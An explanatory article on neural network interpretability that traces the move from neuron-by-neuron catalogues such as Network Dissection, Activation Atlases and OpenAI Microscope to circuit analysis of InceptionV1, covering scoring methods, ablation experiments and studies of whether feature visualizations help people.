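# From Neuron Atlases to Circuit Analysis in Neural Network Interpretability

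## What neurons, features and circuits are

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network produces the right outputs. Engineers choose the procedure but not what the network learns from it, and nothing in the finished network labels what each weight does. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what a trained network has learned and how it turns inputs into outputs.

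Much of this research has taken one of two routes. In the first, researchers go through a network's neurons, its smallest computing elements, and label each with a picture, some example inputs or the name of a concept such as "dog". The result is a catalogue, described here as a neuron atlas, though that is not an established technical term. The Activation Atlas, a 2019 method with a similar name, shows combinations of neurons rather than individual ones. In the second route, circuit analysis, researchers follow the connections and try to work out how several parts of the network compute an answer together. The large atlases came first, from 2017 onwards, and much of the field has since moved to circuits. Both routes rely on a few ideas, some of them much older than today's networks.

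### Neurons, activations and directions

A neuron, or unit, receives a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant b, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero:

activation = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A neuron's activation is the value it computes for a given input, and a neuron "fires" when its activation is high. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from earlier ones. Training examples specify what the last layer should output. Smolensky noted in *Proper treatment of connectionism* that they don't specify values for the hidden layers before it, so researchers have to find out what hidden neurons represent after training.

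In a layer, one can measure weighted combinations of neurons as well as single neurons. An imaginary layer that processes pictures of fruit might have two neurons, A responding to red light and B to green. A tomato produces the activations (5, 1), a lemon (5, 5) and a lime (1, 5). The lemon activates both neurons strongly because yellow things reflect both kinds of light. Neuron A has the same activation for the tomato and the lemon, but the difference A − B is 4 for the tomato, 0 for the lemon and −4 for the lime. Such a weighted combination is called a direction because its weights, here (1, −1), can be drawn as an arrow in the plane whose axes are the two activations. The direction (1, 1) gives 6, 10 and 6, roughly the brightness of the fruit. Each neuron is also a direction, (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, but the layer has infinitely many others, which a list of what its neurons respond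 to leaves out.

The word "feature" has no settled definition. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, the essay that launched the circuits programme, use it for a numerical function of the input, and claim that a network's features correspond to directions in activation space, often to single neurons. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, reserve it for units of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent ones. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add the causal condition that changing the feature must change the behaviour that goes with the concept. Most of the literature uses "feature" to mean a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction. If features are directions, a layer's activations on any input are approximately a sum of those directions, each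 multiplied by the strength of its feature. The idea that features are directions is a hypothesis with evidence for and against it, and Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings.

### One neuron per concept, or many

The hope that single neurons have readable meanings came from neuroscience. Barlow (1969), in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, recalled the 1959 announcement by Jerome Lettvin and his associates that the frog's retina has five classes of output cell, each responding to its own specific pattern in space and time. Barlow, a British neuroscientist who had worked on the same cells, at first believed little of it. But in 1972 his *Single Units and Sensation* turned the idea into a doctrine of five "dogmas". One of them holds that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons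 as possible. Taken to its extreme, this yields the "grandmother cell", an imagined neuron that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother. Barlow's own position was milder, since the smallest sufficient number of neurons need not be one. His first dogma also emphasized interactions between cells, which is closer to circuit analysis than the grandmother cell suggests.

A local code uses one unit to represent each thing. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts this with a distributed code, in which a pattern of activity over many units represents each thing and each unit helps represent many things. The imaginary fruit layer uses a small distributed code, since it represents "lemon" with both neurons at 5 rather than with a single neuron.

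One argument for distributed codes is their precision. Suppose that n on-off units record the position of a dot on a sheet of paper. A local code divides the sheet into n separate squares and assigns one unit to each, so the number of distinguishable steps along a line grows only with the square root of n. A hundred units give ten steps. Hinton and colleagues instead give each unit a large circular zone of radius r and let the zones overlap. The set of active units changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone, and a line across the sheet crosses more edges when the circles are bigger, so the precision grows in proportion to n × r. In a space of k dimensions it grows with n × rᵏ⁻¹, so doubling the radius in six dimensions makes the combined code 32 times more precise, even though each unit alone locates the dot less precisely. The scheme breaks down when many dots are present at once.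 A similar limit appears in the theory of superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons.

Distributed codes also generalise without an added mechanism. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it changes the connections of the units active for "chimpanzee". Many of those units are also active for "gorilla", so its predictions about gorillas change too. In a local code, the gorilla unit's connections would not change.

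Distributed representations make a network harder to interpret. Hinton and colleagues granted that a local unit works as a "handle" that makes it easier for the designer to know what the parts stand for. They also warned that someone who has set every connection by hand may only think they understand the network, if its behavior depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences. In trained networks, the same difficulty appears in polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated kinds of input, such as cats and cars.

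### What an atlas records and what a circuit records

Sejnowski (1987) listed two separate open questions about the cerebral cortex: how signals in neurons represent information, and how networks of neurons cooperate in transforming it. An atlas addresses the first question by recording which inputs raise each neuron's activation. A circuit addresses the second by describing how the network computes a particular output.

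Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network whose nodes are neurons or directions and whose edges are the weights between them. (If the nodes are directions u and v, and W is the matrix of weights between the two layers, the weight of the edge is uWvᵀ.) Barez and colleagues use a looser definition that suits language models better, in which a node can be a whole component of the network and an edge can be any flow of information between nodes. They also distinguish circuits that account for an ability across a set of prompts from circuits that account for the answer to one prompt.

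A complete atlas may not reveal the circuit. Two small networks could each have a neuron for wheels, a neuron for windows and an output neuron for cars. In the first, the car neuron computes ReLU(wheel + window − 1), so it needs both. In the second, it computes ReLU(wheel) and has no connection to the window neuron. If the atlas is built only from pictures of cars and empty beaches, both networks get the same three entries, "wheels", "windows" and "cars".

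| Case | Wheel neuron | Window neuron | Car neuron, first network | Car neuron, second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty beach | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bicycle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Photograph of a car, window neuron forced to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Adding bicycles to the atlas's collection would correct the entry for the second car neuron to "anything with wheels". A reader would still have to guess which of the earlier neurons the output depends on, and with thousands of neurons that tend to fire together, that guess is unreliable. Circuit analysis, in turn, needs something like an atlas to start from, because a weight of 1 between two neurons can be interpreted only once someone knows what both neurons respond to.

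### Observing an activation and changing it

On the collection of cars and empty beaches, the window neuron in both networks fires whenever the network outputs "car". The intervention in the last row of the table, forcing the neuron to zero, shows that only the first network uses it. This is an example of ablation, in which researchers replace a component's activation with zero or its average value and see what the network can no longer do. Steering means raising or lowering an activation to change the output. For example, setting the window neuron to 1 on the picture of the bicycle makes the first network output "car". Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a run on another input.

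Atlases draw on experiments as well as observation. To make a picture for a neuron, researchers can adjust an image step by step until the neuron fires strongly. Olah and colleagues rightly count this as causal evidence, but it shows only what makes the neuron fire, not how its firing affects later layers.

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort such claims using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with a language model's refusal of harmful requests as the example. On the lowest rung, activations in some layer predict whether the model will refuse. Refusal can then be read off that layer, but an earlier layer may encode something else that causes both the activations and the refusal. On the second rung, a researcher overwrites the activations and the rate of refusal changes. This establishes an effect under the conditions of the test, but not that it is *the*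 mechanism of refusal or that it will hold for new kinds of prompt. The top rung concerns what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt with which it had complied. Joshi and colleagues place automatically written descriptions of features on the lowest rung, because a description that predicts when a feature is active does not confirm what the feature does. Labels on neurons also belong there until somebody tests them by intervening on the neurons.

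### Convolutional networks and transformers

The early atlases describe convolutional networks, which classify images. A neuron in these networks applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so its output is a map of numbers, one for each position. The connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, such as five by five, and a weight's position in the grid matters. For example, a car neuron can have positive weights for windows in the upper part of its grid and for wheels in the lower part. If a weight is negative, the later neuron's activation falls when the earlier neuron fires at that position.

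Language models use a different architecture, the transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of d numbers for each token position. This list is the residual stream. It begins as a representation of the token itself, and every layer then adds to it twice, first from its attention heads and then from its feed-forward block, known as the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). If h is the stream as it enters a layer,

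h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. (Transformers also rescale the stream at each step, which the equations leave out.) At the end, the model converts the stream at the last position into a score for every possible next token.

Attention heads move information between positions. For each position a head computes a query, a key and a value, all three by multiplying the stream by learned matrices. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions available to it, turns the matches into percentages that add up to 100, and adds the values to the stream in those proportions, after one more matrix multiplication. The MLP block works on each position separately:

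MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and the entries of σ(W₁h + b₁) are the MLP neurons. There are usually several times as many neurons as numbers in the stream. A row of W₁ determines what makes one neuron fire, and the matching column of W₂ is what that neuron adds to the stream when it fires. Many recent models use a gated version of the block, which multiplies two such products together, but these models also have neurons in this sense.

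Each block only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the starting representation plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. An attention head in the second layer can therefore directly affect an MLP neuron in the twentieth. The edges of a transformer circuit can skip layers, whereas Olah and colleagues' definition of a circuit, written for image networks, allows edges only between adjacent layers.

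### Why some axes count for more than others

In the fruit layer, neuron A and the difference A − B were both directions, and nothing in the arithmetic made A the better one to study. The nonlinear function can set the neuron directions apart from the others, because it acts on each neuron separately. If two neurons have the totals (1, −1), ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If the axes are first turned by 45 degrees, the same point has the coordinates (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and turning the axes back gives (1, −1). Because the result depends on which axes the network uses, researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis.

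The residual stream has no such step. One could rotate its axes with a matrix Q, rotate whatever the blocks write to the stream in the same way, and undo the rotation in every matrix that reads from it, since (W₁Qᵀ)(Qh) = W₁h. Leaving the rescaling aside, the model would behave exactly the same, though the coordinates of the stream would hold different numbers. An atlas of those coordinates would therefore describe an arbitrary choice of axes, and Bereska and Gavves consider it meaningless even to call them neurons.

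The neurons in MLPs and convolutional networks form a privileged basis, which is the main theoretical reason to expect a neuron-by-neuron catalogue to find anything. This reason is weak, because a privileged basis allows features to line up with neurons but does not force them to. How often they line up in a trained network has to be measured.

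## How Network Dissection matched single units to labelled concepts

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues at MIT, 2017) measured how well the units of image networks match concepts that people have names for. Earlier researchers had asked people to look at the images that most activated a unit and write down what those images had in common, which is slow for a network with thousands of units. Bau's team used images in which the concepts were already marked, so a program could give every unit a label and a score.

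### The images and the score

The researchers assembled these images from five existing datasets and called the result Broden, short for Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset. It covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, object parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the front leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". The team merged synonyms, excluded 29 overly general words such as "machine", and kept only labels with at least ten images.

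To score a unit, the program runs every Broden image through the network and records the unit's activation map. It pools the activations from all positions in all images and finds the threshold T that only 0.5% of them exceed. Each unit has its own threshold, so units with generally weak activations are not at a disadvantage.

The map of a late layer is much coarser than the image, perhaps 13 positions on each side. The program therefore enlarges it to the size of the annotated image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the new positions with weighted averages of their nearest neighbours. It then sets every pixel that reaches T to 1 and all others to 0. The result is a binary mask, M, of the places where the unit fires strongly. If L is the set of pixels that have a certain label, the score for that label is the intersection over union:

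IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The vertical bars denote the number of pixels, and the sums run over all images with at least one label in the concept's category. An IoU of 1 means the mask and the label cover the same pixels in all of these images, and 0 means they never overlap.

Suppose a unit's masks cover 50,000 pixels in total, 60,000 pixels have the label "lamp", and 22,000 pixels are in both groups. The union is 50,000 + 60,000 − 22,000 = 88,000 pixels, so the IoU is 22,000 / 88,000 = 0.25. Lamps often stand on tables, so the same masks might share 10,000 pixels with the label "table", which covers 400,000. The IoU for "table" is then 10,000 / 440,000, or about 0.02. The unit gets the label "lamp" because the program keeps only the best match.

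A unit counts as a detector if its best IoU is above 0.04. This cut-off is lenient, since a mask and a label of equal area pass if they overlap by about 8% of each. But high scores are hard to get because the mask covers only about 0.5% of the total image area. A concept that fills 10% of the total area can't score much above 0.05, even if the whole mask lies inside it.

Bau and colleagues report that moving the cut-off changes how many units count as detectors but not how networks rank against each other. The activation threshold also affects which labels units receive. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the extended version of the paper, describes one unit that responds to paintings and another that responds to horses. With a looser threshold, the best label for both was the colour brown.

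### Whether people agreed with the labels

The human check used AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers, trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. People had already written short descriptions of its units, and raters had confirmed the descriptions of 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer. The researchers treated these 194 as the interpretable units. For each one, new raters saw fifteen images with the most strongly activating regions highlighted and voted on whether a phrase described most of them, without knowing whether a person or the program had supplied the phrase. They accepted 71% of the program's labels and 91% of the human ones.

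The 71% excludes the other 62 units and combines kinds of concept with very different acceptance rates. In the same layer, Zhou and colleagues found that raters accepted 75% of the program's object labels but only 39% of its texture labels, compared with 96% of the texture labels written by people. In the first layer, raters accepted 37% of all the program's labels, which the team attributed to Broden having too few words for simple patterns. The automatic labels were a fair substitute for human labels of objects in late layers, but a poor one for textures.

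### The rotation test

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported "no distinction" between individual high-level units and random linear combinations of them. If they were right, a random direction in a layer could be matched to a concept as easily as a single unit could. An atlas of units would then be one of infinitely many equally good catalogues of the layer, and its interpretable units would reveal nothing special about how the network had organised its concepts.

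Bau and colleagues tested the claim by applying a random rotation to the 256 axes of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new axis was a weighted mixture of the old units. They then scored the new axes the same way they had scored the units. The number of different concepts with at least one detector fell by 80%. Partial rotations produced smaller drops.

The rotation removes no information, since a later step can undo it, as in the residual stream. To check that a network could learn from rotated activations, Zhou and colleagues retrained the upper layers of a scene classifier, once on normal activations and once on rotated ones, and got accuracies of 51.9% and 51.7%. So good classification doesn't require units that match concepts, even though ordinary training produced many of them.

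This is strong evidence against the 2013 claim, at least for this layer and these concepts. The extended paper also suggests how inspection by eye could miss the difference. The top images for one random combination looked like a consistent set of heads, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit. However, the test compares units only with random directions, and a carefully chosen set of directions might match concepts better than the units do.

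The result also depends on the architecture, in a way that fits the argument about privileged bases. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) repeated the test on ResNet-50, a much deeper image network in which blocks of layers add their outputs to a running sum. With the usual ReLU after the sum, rotation again lowered the number of interpretable units. Rotation made no difference in a version they trained without that ReLU, and it raised the number in ConvNeXt, a newer design with no activation function at that point. These last two networks also had far fewer interpretable units before rotation.

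### Comparing whole networks

Because every unit had a score, the MIT researchers could compare networks by what their units detected as well as by accuracy. Colour and texture detectors were most common in the early layers, and object detectors were most common in the late ones. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than networks trained on single objects, probably because scenes contain many objects that help to identify them. A network trained to add colour to greyscale pictures had almost no colour detectors.

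In one comparison, Zhou and colleagues added batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, to AlexNet. Accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of detectors fell considerably. They suspected that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes as it learns. Since a network could lose many of its readable units without getting worse at its task, it was natural to ask whether such units matter at all.

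### Selectivity and importance

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, approached this by removing units one at a time. They first measured how selective each unit was for one class of images:

selectivity = (μₘₐₓ − μᵣₑₛₜ) / (μₘₐₓ + μᵣₑₛₜ)

Here μₘₐₓ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μᵣₑₛₜ is its average for all other classes. The score ranges from 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes to 1 for a unit that fires for only one. The DeepMind team then set the unit's activation to zero and measured how much the network's error on test images rose.

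Morcos and colleagues tested whether removing a network's more selective units did more damage to its performance. In a small network trained to classify handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks of the same design and found that the five that did best on new images tolerated the loss of units better than the five that did worst. They warned that analysing networks through highly selective units might be misleading.

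They added that they had tested selectivity for classes, not features. The difference matters for an atlas because a wheel unit that fires for cars, buses and bicycles has low class selectivity but may be an excellent wheel detector.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), including three of the people behind Network Dissection, replied within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They confirmed that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's effect on overall accuracy, but objected that averaging over classes hides large losses on individual ones. In a classifier with 365 scene classes, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A 23-point loss on one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall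 unit lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points.

For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. The largest of 365 changes in class accuracy would look sizeable partly by chance, so the comparison with random directions is important. When Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer and removed random directions instead, the damage was less concentrated on particular classes. They also removed units one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing ten units this way lowered that class's accuracy by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units had a negligible effect.

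The concept labels also partly predicted a unit's role in the network. The researchers trained a simple classifier to use a unit's match with each concept to predict which scene's recognition accuracy would fall most if they removed the unit. On networks the classifier had not seen, it was right for 38.7% of the units, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among 365 scenes.

The reply shows that single units can be important to particular classes even when average accuracy hardly changes. But it doesn't fully explain the CIFAR-10 result. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a 23-point loss on one of them would lower the average by 2.3 points, which is much harder to miss. Importance also seems to vary widely among units. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes a network in which some units matter for most classes, some for a few and some for none.

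### Removing and adding objects

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, combined labelling with larger interventions. They first replaced the existing annotations with those of a second network, which was trained to outline objects and marked 1,825 concepts in the images. They also counted the top 1% of a unit's activations instead of the top 0.5%.

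The researchers applied Network Dissection to VGG-16, a network with thirteen convolutional layers that they had trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. For each scene, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one harmed the network's ability to recognise that scene. The four most important units for "ski resort" were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree. To measure the effect of removing groups of units, they tested how well the network could tell ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

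| Units left in the layer | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing only the four labelled units lowered ski-resort accuracy to 64.0%. Removing each scene's 20 most important units lowered average accuracy across scenes to 53.0%, close to guessing. So the network relies on a small group of units for each scene, and the labels make the ski-resort group easy to understand. But Bau and colleagues chose the units by how much removing them lowered accuracy on training images, then tested the effect on new images. Choosing units by their labels, for example by removing every snow unit, would have tested the labels more directly.

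Their experiments with image generators came closer to that. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, includes a generator that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. The generator's units are active before the picture exists, so a "tree unit" helps draw a tree rather than detect one. The researchers therefore compared each unit's activation map with the objects in the finished picture. In a generator of kitchens, a middle layer had the most matches, whereas in the scene classifier, the last convolutional layer had the most object detectors.

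Switching off 20 tree units in a generator of outdoor church scenes removed more than half of the tree area. Other objects stayed the same, and the generator filled in the parts of buildings that trees had covered. Activating 20 door units at a chosen place could add a door where one would be plausible, such as in place of a window, but not in the sky or on a tree. The same activation levels produced different doors in different places, and sometimes none.

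These interventions show that the units help produce the objects their labels name, which observation alone could not establish. They also show the limits of the labels. The kitchen generator produced some pictures with windows while its window unit was inactive, so other units must also be able to produce windows. The label "door" also doesn't explain why activating a door unit has no effect in the sky, which depends on how later layers combine the door units with whatever is active around them.

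### Coverage and functional role

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, the philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2023) argues that none of this shows that single units represent human concepts. In his view, a unit represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present, and if removing or changing the unit removes or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions.

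On the first condition, he finds the 2017 scores unimpressive. Even the best examples reach an IoU of only about 0.3, and he sees no justification for the cut-off of 0.04. In ResNet, which has the most detectors, only a small fraction of units pass the cut-off, and only about a quarter of the concepts in the dataset match any unit. Yet up to 37 units share the label "airplane", which fits poorly with the idea that each concept has its own unit.

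The low scores are the weaker part of this objection, because they partly result from the small size of the masks and a unit with a low IoU can still be a useful detector. The airplane unit that Bau and colleagues found in VGG-16 had an IoU of only 0.09, but a threshold on its activation separated pictures of airplanes from pictures of other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The pictures came from a dataset that the network had not been trained on.

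The objection about coverage is harder to answer. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that their method misses concepts that Broden lacks, such as the corner of a room, and very specific ones, such as the leg of a wooden stool. It also misses concepts that several units represent together. A unit without a label may therefore have a meaning the method can't find, or no single meaning, and the score doesn't distinguish between these cases.

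Freiesleben considers the second condition largely unmet, because removing a unit usually does little damage even to single classes. He guesses that removing all 37 airplane units from ResNet would only slightly impair its handling of airplanes. The experiments that removed ten or twenty units show that small groups can be crucial to a class, but they don't refute him, because the researchers had picked those groups for the damage they did. The tree units in the church generator are better evidence against his view, and he praises the work on generators for testing what units do.

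He also cites experiments by Leavitt and Morcos, who found that penalising class selectivity during training could improve a network's performance, while rewarding it made performance worse. Like the rotation test, these results suggest that training often produces units with a clear meaning, but that accuracy doesn't require them.

### How the scoring has held up

Researchers have since proposed many other ways to score a unit's label. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed that most of these methods compare the unit's activations on a set of inputs with whether the concept is present in each one. They illustrate how the methods differ with an imaginary unit that fires for pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

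| Label | Share of activating pictures that fit the label (recall) | Share of pictures fitting the label that activate the unit (precision) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a unit that responds to pets, recall gives "animal" a perfect score although it is too broad, and precision gives "dog" a perfect score although it is too narrow. Only IoU is highest for "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests for any scoring method. One randomly deletes half of a correct concept's labels, and the other adds labels that don't belong. A sound method should give a lower score in both cases. Five of 18 methods passed: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). The researchers treat passing as a minimum requirement, not as proof that a method is reliable.

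The central formula of Network Dissection held up in the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, but its human check did less well. Raters who see only the images that activate a unit most are in effect measuring recall, which can't reveal that a label is too broad, so some of the 71% of labels that raters accepted in 2017 may have been too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues also recommend choosing a label on one set of images and scoring it on another. The 2017 method used Broden for both, which favours whichever of the 1,197 concepts happened to fit those images best. Their tests cover only descriptions of the inputs that activate a unit, and they treat descriptions of a unit's effect on the output as a separate kind of explanation.

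## How InceptionV1 was studied, from pictures of every neuron to the weights between them

Network Dissection could only find concepts that someone had marked in its images beforehand. Chris Olah and his collaborators, first at Google and later at OpenAI, avoided this limit by using the network itself to generate a picture of what each neuron responds to. Most of their work concerned InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. It has about 10,000 neurons and sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. In 2018 Olah began using the weights to try to explain why individual neurons respond to what their pictures show. The group's work on InceptionV1 produced both a neuron atlas and some of the first circuit analyses.

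### Optimising a picture for a neuron

Training adjusts a network's weights while the images stay as they are. Feature visualization, which Erhan and colleagues introduced in a basic form in 2009, does the reverse. The weights stay fixed, and a program adjusts an image until a chosen neuron fires strongly. If x is the image, a list of pixel values that starts as random noise, and a(x) is the neuron's activation, each step is

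x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x

The derivative shows how much a slight change to each pixel would raise or lower the activation, and η sets the step size. After a few hundred steps, the image usually activates the neuron far more strongly than any photograph does.

Left to itself, this procedure tends to produce speckled noise that activates the neuron but doesn't look like anything. Researchers therefore optimise a more complicated objective:

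x* = argmaxₓ [ average over t of a(t(x)) − λR(x) ]

Here t stands for small random shifts, rotations and changes of scale, so the image must still activate the neuron when it is transformed this way. R(x) penalizes noisy images, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The resulting picture depends on these choices as well as on the neuron.

A single picture may also show only one of the things a neuron responds to. To find others, researchers optimise several images at once and add a term that rewards differences between them. The best-known example from InceptionV1 is neuron 4e:55 (number 55 in layer 4e), which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues conclude that it responds to these separately, rather than to some subtle visual property that cats and cars share, because the optimised images contain cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts,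 and nothing in between.

The method works for directions too. If h is the list of activations in a layer and v is a list of weights, the program can maximise v · h instead of the activation of a single neuron.

### From single neurons to averages of a layer

The Activation Atlas of March 2019 used this second option. To make one, researchers run a large collection of photographs through the network and record a whole layer's activations at particular positions in the image. Each record is a list of several hundred numbers, one per neuron. A program arranges hundreds of thousands of these lists on a plane so that similar ones lie close together, then divides the plane into a grid. It averages the lists in each cell and makes a feature visualization of the average.

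In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), the map of one layer of InceptionV1 has regions for animal ears, buildings, food, electronics and watery backgrounds. Each cell represents an average of activations, and larger cells average more of them. Each cell is also labeled with the class that its average most supports, which the researchers estimated with a linear approximation of the effect on the network's final scores.

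In Google's announcement, Carter (2019) compared the contents of these maps to an alphabet of simple concepts that the network combines into more complex ones. This is a little misleading, since each cell shows an average of whole-layer states and may already mix several concepts. But the maps cover combinations of neurons that activate together, which a catalogue of individual neurons would miss.

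The researchers also used the maps to predict mistakes. One map compared frying pans with woks. Most of the differences it showed were sensible, such as frying pans being squarer and woks deeper, but it also showed noodles on the wok side. According to OpenAI, adding noodles to the corner of a picture fooled the network 45% of the time, and other changes that people designed using the maps worked up to 93% of the time. This is a proper experimental test because the researchers found a dependence in the map and then confirmed it by changing the input. It doesn't identify the neurons or weights that connect noodles to woks.

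### OpenAI Microscope

In 2020 OpenAI published *Microscope*, a full neuron atlas. It displayed feature visualizations for every neuron in the significant layers of a set of well-known image networks (the announcement gives their number as both eight and nine). Such visualizations already existed, and the software for making them was public, but making them for a whole network could take hundreds of hours of GPU time. With *Microscope*, looking up a neuron took seconds instead of minutes.

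Every neuron also had its own web address. This helped because at least five versions of InceptionV1 were in circulation, and researchers at different institutions could not always be sure they were discussing the same neuron. OpenAI gives the example of someone who claims that neuron 4c:447 is a car detector, built from the wheel detector 4b:373 and the window detector 4b:237. If the claim includes links to all three neurons, anyone who doubts it can look at them.

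That example is already a claim about a circuit. The atlas named the neurons, which made it possible to discuss the connections between them. The team also credits the quick lookup with the discovery of high-low frequency detectors. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side of a boundary and smooth, blurry areas on the other, a pattern that often marks the edge of an object in front of an out-of-focus background. Nobody had proposed such a detector in advance, and a list of labelled concepts like Broden would not have contained it.

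Goh and colleagues (2021) applied the same techniques to CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes single neurons that respond to one subject in very different forms. A Spider-Man neuron fires for photographs and drawings of the character and for an image of the written word "spider", and more weakly for other characters from the comics. Some neurons encode stereotypes, and a terrorism neuron, for example, responds to the Middle East. When the researchers taped a note with the word "iPod" to an apple, CLIP classified it as an iPod with near certainty. The model had to choose a single class, so it may well have registered the apple too. CLIP can often recognise pictures of San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron and no obvious combination of neurons that would explain the ability.

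### Do the pictures help people?

For several years, nobody measured how much people learn from feature visualizations. Borowski and colleagues measured this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021). They showed participants some reference images that strongly activate a unit of InceptionV1 and some that weakly activate it, then asked which of two new photographs activates the unit more.

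| Reference images | Correct answers with several references | Correct answers with one reference |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | 82% | 65% |
| Photographs from the dataset | 92% | 73% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

The optimised pictures helped participants, but ordinary photographs, included as a baseline, helped more. Participants were also faster and more confident with photographs. This held for both experts and lay people, and for both randomly chosen and hand-picked units.

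Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the method to nine networks, collecting more than 130,000 answers about 767 units. None of the newer networks had units that were easier to understand than those of InceptionV1, and units in some of the latest looked harder. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets helped. InceptionV1 may therefore have been an unusually readable choice for the work on circuits.

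Both experiments are fairly easy tests. A person needs only a rough idea of a unit's meaning to tell a photograph that strongly activates it from one that barely does, and could get 92% right without knowing how the unit responds to the many photographs in between.

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos and colleagues, 2023) raised a different worry, that a network can in principle process feature visualizations differently from photographs because the optimised images don't look like photographs. Geirhos and colleagues built such networks by adding components that distinguish feature visualizations from photographs and change a unit's response accordingly. The visualizations of these units showed arbitrary pictures the researchers had chosen, while the network processed photographs as before. They also found that in unmodified networks, feature visualizations and photographs take quite different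 routes through the layers.

The tampered networks show that a picture alone can't be trusted if somebody has a motive to mislead. Nobody had tampered with InceptionV1, so the finding about unmodified networks is more relevant here. It means that what maximally activates a neuron may reveal little about how the neuron behaves on real input. The circuits researchers had always paired the optimised pictures with photographs, and for some neurons they did much more.

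### The three claims and the case for curve detectors

*Zoom In* put forward three claims, which its authors called speculative:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can rigorously study and understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also rigorously study and understand.
3. Analogous features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks. This is the universality claim.

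The first claim was contentious in 2020. Many researchers took meaningful neurons for granted, while others thought that image networks respond mostly to texture and that people were misreading neurons that seemed meaningful. The team chose curve detectors as a test case because they fall between the two positions. Almost everyone agreed that early layers contain edge detectors, and a curve is only modestly more complex than an edge. Curves are also easy to draw, so researchers can make as many test images as they need.

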